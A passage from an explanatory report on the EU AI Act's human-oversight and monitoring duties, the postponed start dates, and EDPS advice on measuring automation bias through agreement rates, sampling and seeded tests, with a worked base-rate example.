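| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation according to the instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months |
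| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual in a law, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias. The students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed wrong alerts despite a warning. A vendor could put a similar warning in its manual without measuring how often radiologists accept its system's mistakes.

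The feedback clause in Article 15 covers systems that "continue to learn" after release, which clearly includes a model that updates itself every night. It is less clear whether the clause applies to the clinic's vendor, which releases a new version trained on the clinic's reports once a year. Article 10 helps to fill this gap. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a duty to manage data quality. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

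Monitoring also depends on the provider and the deployer sharing information. The vendor can't discover that radiologists have come to defer to the model unless the clinic sends it data, and the clinic can't examine how the vendor retrains the model. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends that hospitals and vendors work together on compliance throughout a system's use. It cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

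These duties don't apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the starting date, which was correct when they published their guide in June. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, then postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as hiring and deciding who receives public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which probably includes the clinic's system because it is a medical device.

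Even when the duties apply, they would cover few systems like those in the four cases. A model like the Dutch one would be high-risk. Cigna's reviews and the Home Office's tool operate outside the EU and might also fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs rather than only follow rules that people wrote. Other parts of the Act apply to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, but flattering its users doesn't by itself make it high-risk.

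None of these articles sets a numerical threshold, and the Act contains no maximum agreement rate, minimum review time or limit on the share of wrong recommendations people may accept. A maximum agreement rate would penalise people for following an accurate system, but the law could limit the share of wrong recommendations people accept in seeded cases, much as the EU already requires airport screeners to meet a minimum hit rate.

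A clinic could set its own threshold using information that the Act should make available. Article 15 requires the vendor to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the clinic can calculate the agreement rate if it records final decisions alongside the system's logs. From these two figures, it can work out the minimum share of wrong recommendations that its radiologists accepted. This is only a rough estimate, since the vendor may have measured accuracy on easier scans or different patients.

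### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published more practical advice, without legal interpretation, in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper examines common assumptions about human oversight, such as the belief that a decision isn't automated if a person signs it, and concludes that many are wrong. It covers systems with fixed rules as well as AI, so its advice also applies to tools like PxDx and IPIC.

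The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. This reverses the usual burden of proof. Cigna and the Home Office pointed to the person who makes the final decision, but under this approach they would also need evidence that this person's involvement improves the outcome.

According to the paper, external auditors should look for that evidence by examining how far operators depend on the system. The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask questions, but accepts that it may reflect justified trust. Auditors should also check whether operators should record their own judgement before seeing the system's, whether they have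 enough time, and whether their employer encourages them to disagree.

Working conditions and pressure from managers can keep people from overriding a system even when they have the authority to do so. A Polish system sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and advisers could change its decisions. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The EDPS also describes experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. The rate at which operators agree with a system is therefore not enough to identify automation bias, because an operator may agree out of obedience to a manager rather than trust in the software.

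When there are too many decisions to check individually, the EDPS suggests reviewing a representative sample, with more checks on high-risk cases and those where the system is uncertain. It warns that sampling finds errors only after they may have caused harm, and does not help people whose cases are left out. It also recommends testing operators' attention with simulated anomalies, and cites threat image projection at airports as a model.

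The paper sets no numerical threshold either. It describes an urgent need for standard measures of how well human oversight works. Without them, a regulator who learns that officers followed a system in 95% of cases has no agreed way to decide whether that is too often.

### Why four cases can't supply a base rate

The four cases show that organisations can overlook or misread warning signs they already have. The cases can't show how common feedback loops or automation bias are, because journalists, campaigners and parliaments choose cases where they suspect something has gone wrong. Exposure also depends on luck. The public learned about PxDx because former employees talked and somebody provided internal records, and about IPIC because Privacy International kept asking for documents.

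Nor do the cases show how often sound systems give the same signals. Suppose 1,000 organisations use decision software, and 50 of them have a serious problem with over-reliance. In 40 of those 50, operators agree with the software at least 95% of the time. Sound systems can also have a high agreement rate, and nobody knows how many do:

| Sound systems with 95% agreement (of 950) | Faulty systems with 95% agreement (of 50) | Share of high-agreement systems that are faulty |
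|---|---|---|
| 19 | 40 | 68% |
| 380 | 40 | 10% |

In the first row, a regulator who sees 95% agreement should strongly suspect a problem. In the second row, nine out of ten investigations would find nothing wrong. But a journalist who exposed all 40 faulty systems would write the same 40 stories in either case.

Published cases may also be unrepresentative of harmful feedback loops. A loop that works through training data can make a system's records look better, so it may attract fewer complaints and less scrutiny than an obviously careless process. Scandals could therefore overrepresent failures with a shocking number, such as 1.2 seconds, relative to failures in which every number looks good.

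A regulator could estimate the true rates by choosing systems at random, not just those that drew complaints, and having a sample of each system's decisions re-reviewed blind. It would need to publish agreement rates and review times for every system, including those that turned out to be sound. Holdouts or comparisons of successive versions could then show which faulty systems had a feedback loop and which only had operators who deferred to the system.
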